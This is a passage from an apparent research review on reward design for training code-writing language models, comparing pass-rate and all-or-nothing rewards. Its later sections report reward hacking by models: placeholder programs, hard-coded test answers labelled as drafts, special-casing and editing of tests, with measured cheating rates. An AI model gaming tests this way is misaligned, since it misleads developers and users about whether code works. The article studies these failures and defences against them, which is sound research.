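A difference of two percentage points is about eight of the 403 test problems. For the first model under GRPO, the all-or-nothing run solved 231 test problems with at least one of 16 programs, and the pass-rate run solved 224. The all-or-nothing run solved 15 problems that the pass-rate run missed, and missed eight that the pass-rate run solved. If the two rewards were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The same reward did better in all four comparisons, which is somewhat stronger evidence, though the comparisons share the same test problems.

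The training problems provide a more direct check on the main argument for partial credit, that it teaches a model to solve problems on which it would otherwise get no signal. By the end, both runs had solved the same 2,650 of the 3,521 training problems and failed on the same 774, so they agreed on 97 per cent. The pass-rate run solved 45 of the 819 problems that the all-or-nothing run failed on, or about one in eighteen, while the all-or-nothing run solved 52 that the pass-rate run did not.

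Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the same model with GRPO:

- The reweighted reward pays more for hard tests, an idea they took from the technical report on MiMo, a model from Xiaomi. They estimated the difficulty of each test from how often three models, one of them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B itself, passed it. They then sorted the tests of each problem into easy, medium and hard. This variant reached 40.4 per cent on pass@1 and 55.3 per cent on pass@16.
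- The two-stage reward uses the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6 and 57.8 per cent, almost identical to the all-or-nothing run.

The two-stage result suggests that the early lead came only from faster learning, since a model that started with partial credit finished at the same level it would have reached without it.

### Why the extra signal did not help

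Li and colleagues first checked whether the pass rate gave more information in practice than the all-or-nothing reward. If a problem's tests tend to pass or fail together, the pass rate is nearly always 0 or 1, and the two rewards hardly differ. Excluding groups in which every program earned the same reward, they found that 77.5 per cent contained at least three different rewards. In those groups, 47.2 per cent of the programs earned something between 0 and 1. The pass rate therefore gave plenty of extra information, and they next examined which way it pushed training.

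They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and chose 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test, since partial credit should matter most there. For each problem, they obtained a correct program from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They then made one small training update from the 16 programs and measured whether the model had become more likely to write DeepSeek-R1's program.

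On average, the pass-rate update made the correct program only slightly more likely. With an all-or-nothing reward, the update does nothing, because all the advantages are zero when the group contains no correct program. For comparison, they added a reworded copy of the correct program to the group, gave it a reward of 1 and repeated the update. The original correct program then became clearly more likely under either reward.

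The probe is narrow because it tracks a single correct program, written by another model, when a problem may have many. Training could improve how a model reads the input or handles unusual cases without making that program much more likely. The comparison also favours full solutions, since it adds a rewording of the program whose probability it measures.

To see why the change was so small, Li and colleagues repeated the update with one program at a time. In many groups, the updates from some programs made the correct program more likely and the updates from others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled out when added together.

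The final step was to find out which programs pulled in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one and name the type of error. They called a program helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small fix might complete it. They called it harmful if it used a different basic algorithm, was too slow or relied on rules of thumb that happened to suit the tests, such as special-casing. Two measurements followed:

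- In 318 of the 392 groups, the judge found both helpful and harmful programs. In 116 of those 318, or 36.5 per cent, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one.
- In 225 of the 392 groups, or 57.4 per cent, a harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage. The update therefore made a harmful program more likely and a helpful one less likely.

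In the first measurement, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one in the other 202 groups. The pass rate ranked the two kinds correctly more often than not, but errors were frequent enough to weaken the signal.

The second measurement depends heavily on the judge. When Li and colleagues reworded the instructions in three ways and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of groups with a conflict fell to between 21.5 and 26.6 per cent. With DeepSeek-R1 judging under the same reworded instructions, the share was between 21.7 and 41.9 per cent. The first measurement varied less, staying between 28.8 and 37.4 per cent in every version.

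The labels are open to question, because a slow program with correct logic counts as harmful even though it may be a step towards a fast one. The probe gives some evidence that it is not, since a useful step should have made the correct program more likely, but the probe measures the effect of only one update.

### A near miss among brute-force programs

One problem shows how the ranking goes wrong. Given a grid of whole numbers, a program must produce a second grid in which each position holds the remainder when the product of all the other numbers in the first is divided by 12,345. One of the model's programs multiplied the whole grid into one number and divided that by each element in turn. This works on small grids, but the number grows with every element, and the program ran out of time on large ones. It passed 84 per cent of the tests. Another program was closer to the correct solution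 but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward gave the brute-force program the larger advantage.

The numbers in a small group show how this happens. Suppose that, out of eight programs, two use brute force and pass 80 per cent of the tests, one is a near miss that passes 20 per cent, and five pass none. The mean reward is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 8 = 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.338. The advantages are:

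| Program | Pass rate | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two brute-force programs | 0.8 | 1.70 | 0.66 |
| The near miss | 0.2 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Each of the five others | 0 | −0.67 | −0.26 |

Both methods give a program a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group mean, so switching from GRPO to RLOO changes the size of each advantage but not its sign. The near miss has a reward just below the mean and becomes very slightly less likely, while both brute-force programs become much more likely. An all-or-nothing reward would give every program 0 and leave the model unchanged.

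The near miss falls below the mean only because of the two brute-force programs. If the other seven programs had failed every test, GRPO would have given the near miss an advantage of 2.65.

The brute-force programs also gain when the group contains a correct solution. Suppose one of the five failures had been fully correct instead. The pass-rate reward then gives the correct program an advantage of 1.59, each brute-force program 1.10 and the near miss −0.37. The all-or-nothing reward gives the correct program 2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. The near miss gets about the same advantage under both rewards. The main difference is that the pass-rate reward still reinforces the brute-force programs along with the correct one.

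Reshaping the pass rate does not necessarily help the near miss. In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a programming model with what they call a squared-incentive reward. Squaring the pass rates in the original group of eight turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.2 into 0.04. GRPO then gives the brute-force programs an advantage of 1.73 each and the near miss −0.46, because squaring widens the relative gap between them. Squaring would help only if the program with the higher pass rate were closer to a full solution.

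### Other comparisons

Mistral had already tried and abandoned a reward based on the fraction of tests passed, which *Magistral* lists among its unsuccessful approaches. Mistral's standard reward gives 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 for a program that passes every selected test. After 250 updates, a 24-billion-parameter model trained with the fractional reward scored 2 per cent lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with the standard reward.

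The pass-rate run did train faster. Mistral discards every group in which all the rewards are the same, and it threw away a third as much data with the pass-rate reward. The all-or-nothing run therefore had to generate more programs to fill each batch. Comparing the runs after an equal number of updates leaves out that extra work, so the gap might be smaller if both used the same amount of computation.

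Response length also grew more slowly under the pass-rate reward. This may be part of the explanation, because Mistral found elsewhere in the report that reward rises with the logarithm of response length. Mistral suggests two other causes. Partial rewards may give a false signal in favour of incorrect solutions, and they may react to minor differences between implementations.

Mistral's version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation across a larger batch of groups, so partial solutions in a group with no full success do not automatically get the same advantage as a full success. The pass-rate reward still did slightly worse, which fits Li and colleagues' result with RLOO. *Beyond Binary* similarly reports that its own method, VeRPO, did worse with the raw pass rate alone than GRPO did with an all-or-nothing reward, especially on harder benchmarks.

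The clearest success for partial credit comes from problems that a model cannot solve at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The paper introduces a new programming notation for the factories, so the model could not have read solutions in that form during earlier training. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced no full solution in 128 attempts per puzzle.

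The choice of reward then made a large difference:

- With an all-or-nothing reward, the model made no progress, because no program ever earned anything.
- With the pass rate alone, the score rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
- With the pass rate first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, the share of full solutions stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more updates and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

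This is the same two-stage design that brought Li and colleagues no gain, and the difference in results probably comes from the problems. The all-or-nothing run in their comparison solved 2,702 of the 3,521 training problems, so most of the set gave a training signal without partial credit. Their problems also varied widely, whereas the 742 training puzzles in the Manufactoria family all require the same kind of factory, so a method that works on one can help with the rest. Sun and colleagues point out that in a large mixed collection, a model rarely sees any one hard problem often enough to solve it.

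Training first on the pass rate did not work for every family. On a harder one, the score rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed all the tests. The model also mastered the original family without partial credit, after training on easier puzzles and then on a related family that involves matching patterns of colours. A different family of similar difficulty, which treats the colours as digits of a number, did not prepare it. Easier problems can therefore replace the pass rate as a first stage if they teach the right skill, but a developer may not have a suitable set of them.

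### How far these results reach

The models were small. The largest in the comparison by Li and colleagues has 7 billion parameters, and Mistral's trial used one with 24 billion. A stronger model solves more problems completely, so partial credit makes less difference, but developers may also give it harder problems, which it again rarely solves completely.

None of the comparisons by Li and colleagues used a value network, the second network that proximal policy optimization trains to predict the reward. This network can make a new prediction at each point in a response, so different parts of a program can receive different advantages. Training might then reward the correct first half of a nearly correct program and penalise the error that follows. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods without a value network.

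They also report a single result for each setting, without error bars or repeated runs from different random starting points (seeds). Experiments by Plesner and colleagues give a rough idea of how much results vary between identical runs. Four runs of Qwen3 8B with the same settings and true test results had a standard deviation of 1.3 points at the same stage of training, though on a different measure and only 90 problems. Differences of two points between single runs could easily arise by chance, so the evidence that the pass-rate reward brings no large gain is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

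Li and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the training settings fixed, so neither reward had settings tuned to suit it. They also could not reproduce MiMo's weighting exactly, because Xiaomi has not published all the details. Their problems are short Python exercises, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for agents that work on whole software projects, where a single task may involve many separate changes.

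Their measure of success counts only programs that pass every test, which are also the only ones that receive the all-or-nothing reward. A developer whose users benefit from a partly working program would need a different measure, and the pass-rate reward might do better on it.

The comparisons also provide little evidence on whether the pass rate tolerates faulty tests, as it is supposed to. The builders of the LeetCode collection had checked its tests against known solutions, and Mistral had discarded or corrected suspect tests before training, so both studies compared the two rewards on tests with many of the faults already removed.

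## Special-casing tests and submitting placeholder programs

A brute-force program solves a problem for small inputs, but other programs can earn partial credit without solving it for any input. Some special-case the tests, and others are placeholders that run without error but make no attempt at the task.

### How a program earns credit without a solution

Suppose an exercise gives a list of whole numbers and asks whether any way of dividing them into two groups gives both groups the same sum. The program has to print "yes" or "no". The exercise has 20 tests:

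- The right answer is "no" in 12 tests and "yes" in the other eight.
- Fourteen tests use lists short enough for a program to try every division within the time limit.
- Three tests repeat examples from the prompt, two with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".

| Program | Tests passed | Pass-rate reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints "no" for every list | 12 | 0.6 | 0 |
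| Stores the answers to the three examples and prints nothing otherwise | 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Stores the answers to the three examples and prints "no" otherwise | 14 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Tries every division and runs out of time on long lists | 14 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Prints "0" for every list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a fast, correct method | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The program that stores three answers and otherwise prints "no" passes as many tests as the brute-force program, although it never adds up any numbers. If both were in the same rollout group, GRPO would give them the same advantage.

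Constant outputs work best when a problem has few possible answers. They can also pass some tests in exercises with numerical answers, because many of these ask for 0 or −1 when a case has no solution.

The program that prints "0" earns nothing from the pass rate here, so it gets credit only if developers also reward programs for running. They have a reason to, since a program that runs is usually closer to working than one that crashes, and a model that rarely solves anything could learn from the difference.

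### A reward of 0.2 for running without error

*Agnostics*, a project that trains models to write in less common programming languages, tested such a reward in August 2025. Its verifier checks only what a program prints. The experiment trained Qwen3 4B on 5,369 programming-competition problems in Lua, a scripting language much rarer in training data than Python. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem.

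A program earned 1 if it passed every test, 0.2 if it finished without an error but printed a wrong answer, and nothing if it crashed or timed out.

A placeholder collects 0.2 every time. Suppose a real attempt succeeds with probability *q*, crashes or times out with probability *c*, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its expected reward is

$$q + 0.2\,(1 - q - c)$$

This is more than 0.2 only if *q* is greater than *c*/4, so a real attempt that never crashes or times out is never worse than a placeholder. If 40 per cent of attempts crash or time out, the model needs a success rate above 10 per cent to do better than a placeholder. Before training, Qwen3 4B solved 11 per cent of the problems in a Lua version of LiveCodeBench. On problems of that difficulty, a placeholder would score higher on average if more than 44 per cent of the model's attempts crashed or timed out.

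GRPO makes the condition stricter once placeholders are common. If 31 of the 32 programs in a group are placeholders and one is a real attempt, the attempt has an advantage of 5.57 if it succeeds, −5.57 if it crashes and 0 if it prints a wrong answer. For training to favor real attempts, they must then succeed more often than they crash, rather than a quarter as often. If all 32 programs are placeholders, the update doesn't discourage them.

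*Agnostics* trained two models with the partial reward and compared them with one trained on the all-or-nothing reward. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed every test:

| Reward in training | Lua version of LiveCodeBench | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

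Both models trained with partial credit still scored well above the untrained model's 11 per cent on LiveCodeBench, so they did learn some Lua. The gap between the two rewards on that benchmark may be partly chance, since two repeat runs with the all-or-nothing reward scored 19.87 and 21.58, though those runs may have used an earlier version of the training problems.

The gap on the Codeforces problems is much larger. The scores are equivalent to solving 26 of the 105 problems with the all-or-nothing reward and 14 to 16 with partial credit. These problems come from the same collection as the training problems, which may be why a habit learned in training shows up most strongly there. *Agnostics* reports no repeat runs with the all-or-nothing reward on this set.

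The training records support the explanation that the models learned to exploit the 0.2. The average reward from the partial component rose clearly faster than that from full solutions. In the responses the researchers inspected, the models often claimed to be writing a "draft" answer and then submitted a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

*Agnostics* also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only the public tests, the examples shown in the prompt. Models were very likely to write the expected outputs of those tests into the program, again calling it a draft. The paper reports no scores for this variant and uses all-or-nothing reward for its main results.

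That choice worked even in languages in which the model initially solved very few problems. For OCaml and Fortran, the researchers first added a short list of programming tips to the prompt, which took about an hour per language. A success rate as low as 0.09 per cent on the training problems was then enough for learning to start. If every problem had that success rate, 2.8 per cent of groups of 32 attempts would contain a success, and with four groups per update, about one update in nine would include a success. On the Manufactoria puzzles, by contrast, the model had no initial successes.

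### Credit for printing anything

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, went further and gave more than half of the functional reward to programs that pass no tests. They were training DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct, a small programming model, on competition problems that it almost never solved. In their analysis of failed programs from several models, about a quarter of the failures printed nothing, often because the program computed a value and never printed it. An all-or-nothing reward gives such a program the same 0 as one that Python cannot even parse. Their reward has stages:

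| What the program does | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Is valid Python but crashes | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 |
| Prints something but passes no test | 0.6 |
| Passes a share *s* of the tests | 0.6 + 0.4*s* |

The total reward is 0.6 times the functional reward plus 0.4 times a security score, which falls if a program called Bandit finds risky code. A single line that prints "0" has no security faults and gets a functional reward of at least 0.6, so its total reward is at least 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1.

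Compare that line with a real attempt that succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise crashes. The attempt's expected functional reward is

$$q + 0.2\,(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.8q$$

Trying to solve a problem scores more on average than the 0.6 for printing a constant only when *q*, the chance of solving it, is above one half. A model that solves 40 per cent of the problems and crashes on the rest would average 0.52 by trying, so it would score higher by printing a constant. The security score does not change this result if both programs are free of risky code.

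Most failed attempts do not crash, though, and a wrong answer earns the same 0.6 as the placeholder. In Sijwali and Saha's breakdown, about 60 per cent of failures were wrong outputs, 25 per cent printed nothing and 15 per cent were crashes, timeouts or memory errors. If the last group earns 0.2 and none of the failed programs passes a test, a failed attempt earns 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.11 less than a placeholder on average. A success earns 0.4 more, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 22 per cent. The strongest model in their benchmark, with 6.7 billion parameters, passed every test on 14.3 per cent of the problems. The threshold would be lower if some failed programs passed some tests.

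The experiments did not measure whether the model began to submit placeholders. Sijwali and Saha tested four models on only 20 problems each:

| Model | Valid Python | Passed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example solutions | 45% | 0% |
| PPO-simple | 15% | 0% |
| PPO-fresh | 25% | 0% |
| PPO-continue | 60% | 5% |

PPO-continue is the PPO-simple model trained further with partial credit, where PPO stands for proximal policy optimization. It beat the fine-tuned model by three problems on validity and one on tests. Sijwali and Saha did not compare the staged reward with an all-or-nothing one under the same conditions, and they describe the results as a pilot.

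The reported average rewards do not help settle the matter, because they seem to come from a different scoring rule. The fine-tuned model's average is given as 0.40, but if 45 per cent of its programs are valid Python and none contains risky code, the staged formula gives at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.454.

In a June 2026 follow-up that used 100 problems, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained the same small model first with an all-or-nothing reward and then with partial credit. With one attempt per problem, the resulting model wrote valid Python for 63 per cent of the problems and passed at least one test on 9 per cent. Training with the all-or-nothing reward alone left the model worse than the fine-tuned baseline. A model trained with partial credit from the start wrote valid Python for only 27 per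 cent of the problems.

This is some evidence that partial credit can help a very weak model, but both measures are close to what the reward credits. Valid Python is the first stage of the reward, and a constant output can pass one test, as the "no" program does 12 times in the example above. Neither measure counts full solutions, so a model that had learned to print plausible constants could improve on both. The training order is also the reverse of the one that worked on the Manufactoria puzzles.

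### Why DeepCoder used an all-or-nothing reward

Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a programming model with 14 billion parameters, in April 2025. The open-source project Agentica and the company Together AI built it. They trained it with a version of GRPO and gave no partial credit. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the project, a program earned a reward only if it passed the problem's 15 most challenging tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds.

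VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that the purpose was to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple cases. Long inputs help with both because they seldom appear as examples in a prompt and brute force usually runs out of time on them. In the exercise above, only six of the 20 tests use long lists, but a reward based on the 15 longest would include all six.

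The team could be this strict because it had cleaned the data first. It kept about 24,000 problems, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passed all of them. Luo and colleagues had found that flawed or missing tests in popular collections often gave zero or misleading rewards and destabilised training.

DeepCoder scored 60.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, up from 53.0 per cent for the model it started from. The released results do not include a run with partial credit, so they show that an all-or-nothing reward can work at this scale but not that it worked better than partial credit. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a later model that trained on 24,000 problems from the same sources and was also rewarded for the final outcome.

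### When the model can see the tests

An all-or-nothing reward still gives full credit to a program that special-cases every test, and it can strengthen the incentive to special-case when a test is wrong. Suppose one test in a suite of 20 has the wrong expected output. A correct program passes 19 tests, and adding a line that returns the test's wrong value for that input makes it pass all 20. The special case adds 0.05 to the reward under the pass rate and 1 under all-or-nothing scoring. In a group of three correct programs and one with the special case, the special-casing program's advantage under RLOO is the same as these differences, 0.05 and 1. Under GRPO, its advantage is 1.73 with either reward.

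In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used faulty tests of this kind to measure how often finished models cheat. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs to fix in real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same case. They instructed each model to follow the written task and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any model whose program passed every test had broken the instructions.

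OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9 per cent). The models cheated by special-casing, editing the tests and changing how the program compares values, among other methods. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests.

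The amount of access made a large difference:

- When the models could not see the tests, the cheating rate on SWE-bench fell to almost zero. Scores on the original, unaltered tasks also fell.
- When the models could read the tests but not change them, scores on the original tasks recovered. This prevented editing but not special-casing.
- When models could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent. The average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent.

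The instructions also affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one. Allowing a model to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones still cheat on similar tests. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of the time on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview had the lowest rates of any Anthropic model up to its release in April 2026.

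Neither evaluation shows which rewards the companies used in training. Together they show that models still special-case tests when only a full pass counts, but not whether partial credit in training would have made this more or less common.

### What training on visible tests teaches

*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured special-casing before and after training. Its models write a program, see one failed public test and then revise the program. The reward is mainly the pass rate on separate hidden tests, adjusted for formatting and for improvement over the previous attempt. This gives partial credit, but the model cannot raise its reward by storing answers to the public tests.

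To test the trained models, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each problem. They counted the revisions that made a program pass a swapped test while still passing all the correct public tests. GPT-5 sorted these revisions into types, and its labels agreed with the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

| Model | Hard-coded answers | All types of hacking |
|---|---|---|
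| Qwen3 8B before training | 73 | 229 |
| After training on correct tests | 435 | 855 |
| After training that included swapped tests | 15 | 85 |

Hard-coding became six times as common despite the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to follow test results without question because the tests it saw in training were always correct. Special-casing a correct public test also doesn't make a program fail the hidden tests, as long as the rest of the program still works.

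Adding swapped tests to the training data changed this. A program written to pass a wrong public test is likely to do worse on the hidden tests, so the reward now favoured models that ignored bad feedback. The effect was weaker on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where hard-coding rose from 9 cases to 40 and fell to 23 with swapped tests.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce this behaviour so readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs on about 750 programming problems whose verifiers had deliberate flaws of 26 kinds. Models from the Qwen3 family, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to exploit the flaws very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with mistakes that the tests were too thin to catch.

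The difference from *Agnostics* is probably due to how hard the trick is to find. Any model can write a program that prints "0", so such programs appear in ordinary rollouts, where the reward can reinforce them. To exploit many of the verifier flaws EleutherAI studied, the model had to use hints in the prompt to work out how the verifier operated.

### Hidden, numerous and varied tests

Hiding tests limits special-casing under both pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards. If an exercise has three tests and the prompt shows all of them, a program that hard-codes the three answers earns 1 under either reward. Adding 17 hidden tests reduces this to 0.15 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the all-or-nothing reward. Developers can remove the 0.15 by computing the reward from the hidden tests alone.

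Adding more tests has a different effect on each reward. Suppose a program always prints "no", and the developers choose test inputs at random from a large pool:

| Share of inputs with the answer "no" | Expected pass rate | Chance of passing all of 5 tests | All of 15 tests | All of 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.5% |

A program that always returns the same answer soon earns almost nothing as tests are added, if it must pass all of them to get any reward. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, adding tests doesn't change the program's expected reward. Only changing the mix of tests can lower it, and a balanced set of yes-or-no tests still gives the program 0.5. Developers can do better by asking for the two groups of numbers themselves instead of a yes-or-no answer, because hardly any fixed output will be right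 for more than one list.

The tests need varied answers under the all-or-nothing reward too, because a program that always returns the same value can pass 15 tests with the same answer as easily as one. They also need to cover the hard cases. If no test uses a long list, a brute-force program earns 1 under either reward. Giving the hard tests more weight is a separate remedy that leaves the set of tests unchanged.

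Hidden tests must check only what the prompt asks for. Tests for real software can require details that the written task leaves out, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro do. This may partly explain why hiding tests lowered honest scores in ImpossibleBench.

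## Weighting hard tests and rewarding full success

A brute-force solution earns 0.8 in the bag exercise because eight of the ten tests are easy. Developers can keep partial credit and still change that result by giving the hard tests more of the points or by adding a separate reward for passing every test.

### Points for each level of difficulty

Xiaomi weighted tests by difficulty when it trained MiMo, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. *MiMo* (2025) calls this a test difficulty driven reward. The design borrows from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students in which each problem has several subtasks and contestants earn points for each one they complete.

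The tests in a training set do not come sorted into subtasks. Xiaomi therefore had several models write many solutions to each problem, measured how often each test passed, and grouped the tests into levels of difficulty. It tried two ways of awarding the points:

- Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.
- Under the soft scheme, the tests in a level share its points equally, and the program earns the share of each test it passes.

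Suppose a problem has ten easy, ten medium and ten hard tests, worth 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in total:

| Program | Strict reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all easy and medium tests and four hard ones | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Passes six tests at each level, as a constant answer might | 0 | 0.6 |
| Passes everything except one easy test | 0 | 0.98 |

The strict scheme gives no points for scattered passes, which removes most of the reward for a constant answer. But a correct program loses all its points if a single easy test is faulty, as it would under an all-or-nothing reward.

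Neither weighting hard tests nor rewarding full success stops a model from solving only the easy part. In the bag exercise, brute force passes every easy test and earns all their points. If an attempt at the full algorithm succeeds 30 per cent of the time, it earns more on average only when the hard tests are worth more than 70 per cent of the points. This threshold rises as the success rate falls, and the same is true when full success earns a bonus.

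*MiMo* compares both schemes with a baseline in a chart, but its text gives no numbers for the comparison. Li and colleagues' own approximation of the soft scheme brought no gain over an all-or-nothing reward.

### Weights that follow the model

Li and colleagues fixed their weights before training, so a test kept its original weight even after the model had mastered it. In *VeRPO* (also cited as *Beyond Binary*), Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recalculate the weights for every rollout group. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems from a cleaned subset of TACO, with an average of 104 tests each.

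Most of those tests taught the model little. Wang and colleagues call a test easy if more than 80 per cent of the model's programs pass it. Before training, over 90 per cent of the tests were easy in 53 per cent of the TACO problems, 58 per cent of the CodeContests problems and 57 per cent of the problems in a collection called PrimeIntellect. Tests of medium difficulty also became easier during training.

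The weight of a test depends on its pass rate $\rho_j$, the share of programs in the group that pass test *j*:

$$w_j = e^{-2\rho_j}$$

A test that nobody passes has a weight of 1, and a test that everybody passes has a weight of 0.135. The hardest test counts at most 7.4 times as much as the easiest, which is too little to make up for easy tests outnumbering hard ones by a hundred to one. Wang and colleagues call this the cardinality bias, because it comes from the number of tests.

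They illustrate it with 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 0.95 and a weight of 0.15, and ten hard tests, each with a pass rate of 0.20 and a weight of 0.67. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, which earns 13.5. Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones, and earns only 10.9 although it has made progress on the hard part.

Their correction divides each weight by a count of the tests that have a similar pass rate:

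$$w'_j = \frac{w_j}{D_j}, \qquad D_j = \sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_j - \rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over all the problem's tests, and σ is half the standard deviation of their pass rates. A test with the same pass rate as test *j* adds 1 to the sum, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. In the example, *D* is 100 for the easy tests and 10 for the hard ones, so the weights become 0.0015 and 0.067. The easy tests are now worth 0.15 in total and the hard ones 0.67. Program A earns 0.135, and program B earns 0.41.

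### Adding a reward for full success

VeRPO also gives a separate reward for passing every test. In its main experiments, the model has up to four turns to write a program and revise it after seeing the test results. Each turn earns the weighted sum for its program. The whole rollout earns 0.95 raised to the number of turns if the last program passes every test, and 0 otherwise, so a rollout solved on the first turn earns 0.95 and one solved on the third earns 0.86.

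VeRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward. The turn advantage is the turn's reward minus the average over all turns in the group, and the rollout advantage is the rollout's reward minus the average over all rollouts in the group. VeRPO adds the two without dividing by the standard deviation, so a group with small differences in reward produces a small update.

The bag exercise shows how much each part contributes. Take a group in which three rollouts use brute force and one attempts the full algorithm, with a single turn each. A failed attempt passes no tests. The table gives the advantage of the attempt, without division by the standard deviation, and the success rate above which training favours it on average:

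| Reward | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.15 | −0.60 | 80% |
| Difficulty weights only | 0.91 | −1.34 | 60% |
| Pass rate plus full-success reward | 0.86 | −0.60 | 41% |
| Corrected weights | 0.45 | −0.17 | 27% |
| Corrected weights plus full-success reward | 1.17 | −0.17 | 13% |

With the full method, a model must get the full algorithm right more than 13 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent, before attempting it earns more reward than brute force. A model that gets it right one time in twenty would still learn to prefer brute force in this group. Under an all-or-nothing reward, any success rate above zero favours attempting the full algorithm.

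### What the VeRPO experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on several programming benchmarks. Compared with GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward, VeRPO raised the average pass@1 by 1.26 points with one turn and by about 3.1 points with several. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on competition problems from the CodeElo benchmark. They also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the average gain was 3.53 points.

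Partial credit gave many more groups a learning signal. In the multi-turn setting, the all-or-nothing reward gave every rollout the same score in 60 to 70 per cent of groups, so those groups produced no update. Under VeRPO, the share stayed below 25 per cent and fell during training. These figures include both groups in which every rollout succeeded and groups in which every rollout failed.

The CodeElo results separate the parts of the method. All the runs in the table allowed several turns, and the figures come from the January version of the paper:

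| Reward | CodeElo pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward | 31.61 |
| Pass rate only | 33.36 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.23 |
| Corrected weights only | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's full-success reward only | 34.68 |
| Full-success reward plus pass rate | 35.75 |
| Full-success reward plus difficulty weights | 35.11 |
| Full-success reward plus corrected weights (VeRPO) | 40.44 |
| VeRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 38.05 |

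Of the 8.83-point gain over GRPO, 3.07 points came from a run that rewarded only full success, with no credit for partly correct programs. That run differs from GRPO in favoring shorter rollouts and in not dividing by the standard deviation. Corrected partial credit then added the other 5.76 points. Difficulty weights without the correction added only 0.43 points, close to Li and colleagues' finding of no gain.

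The pass-rate figure is less certain than the others. The revised version of May 2026 gives 29.41 instead of 33.36, which would put the pass rate alone below the all-or-nothing reward rather than above it. This four-point change is larger than several of the gaps in the table, which has no error bars.

### Where the distortion comes from

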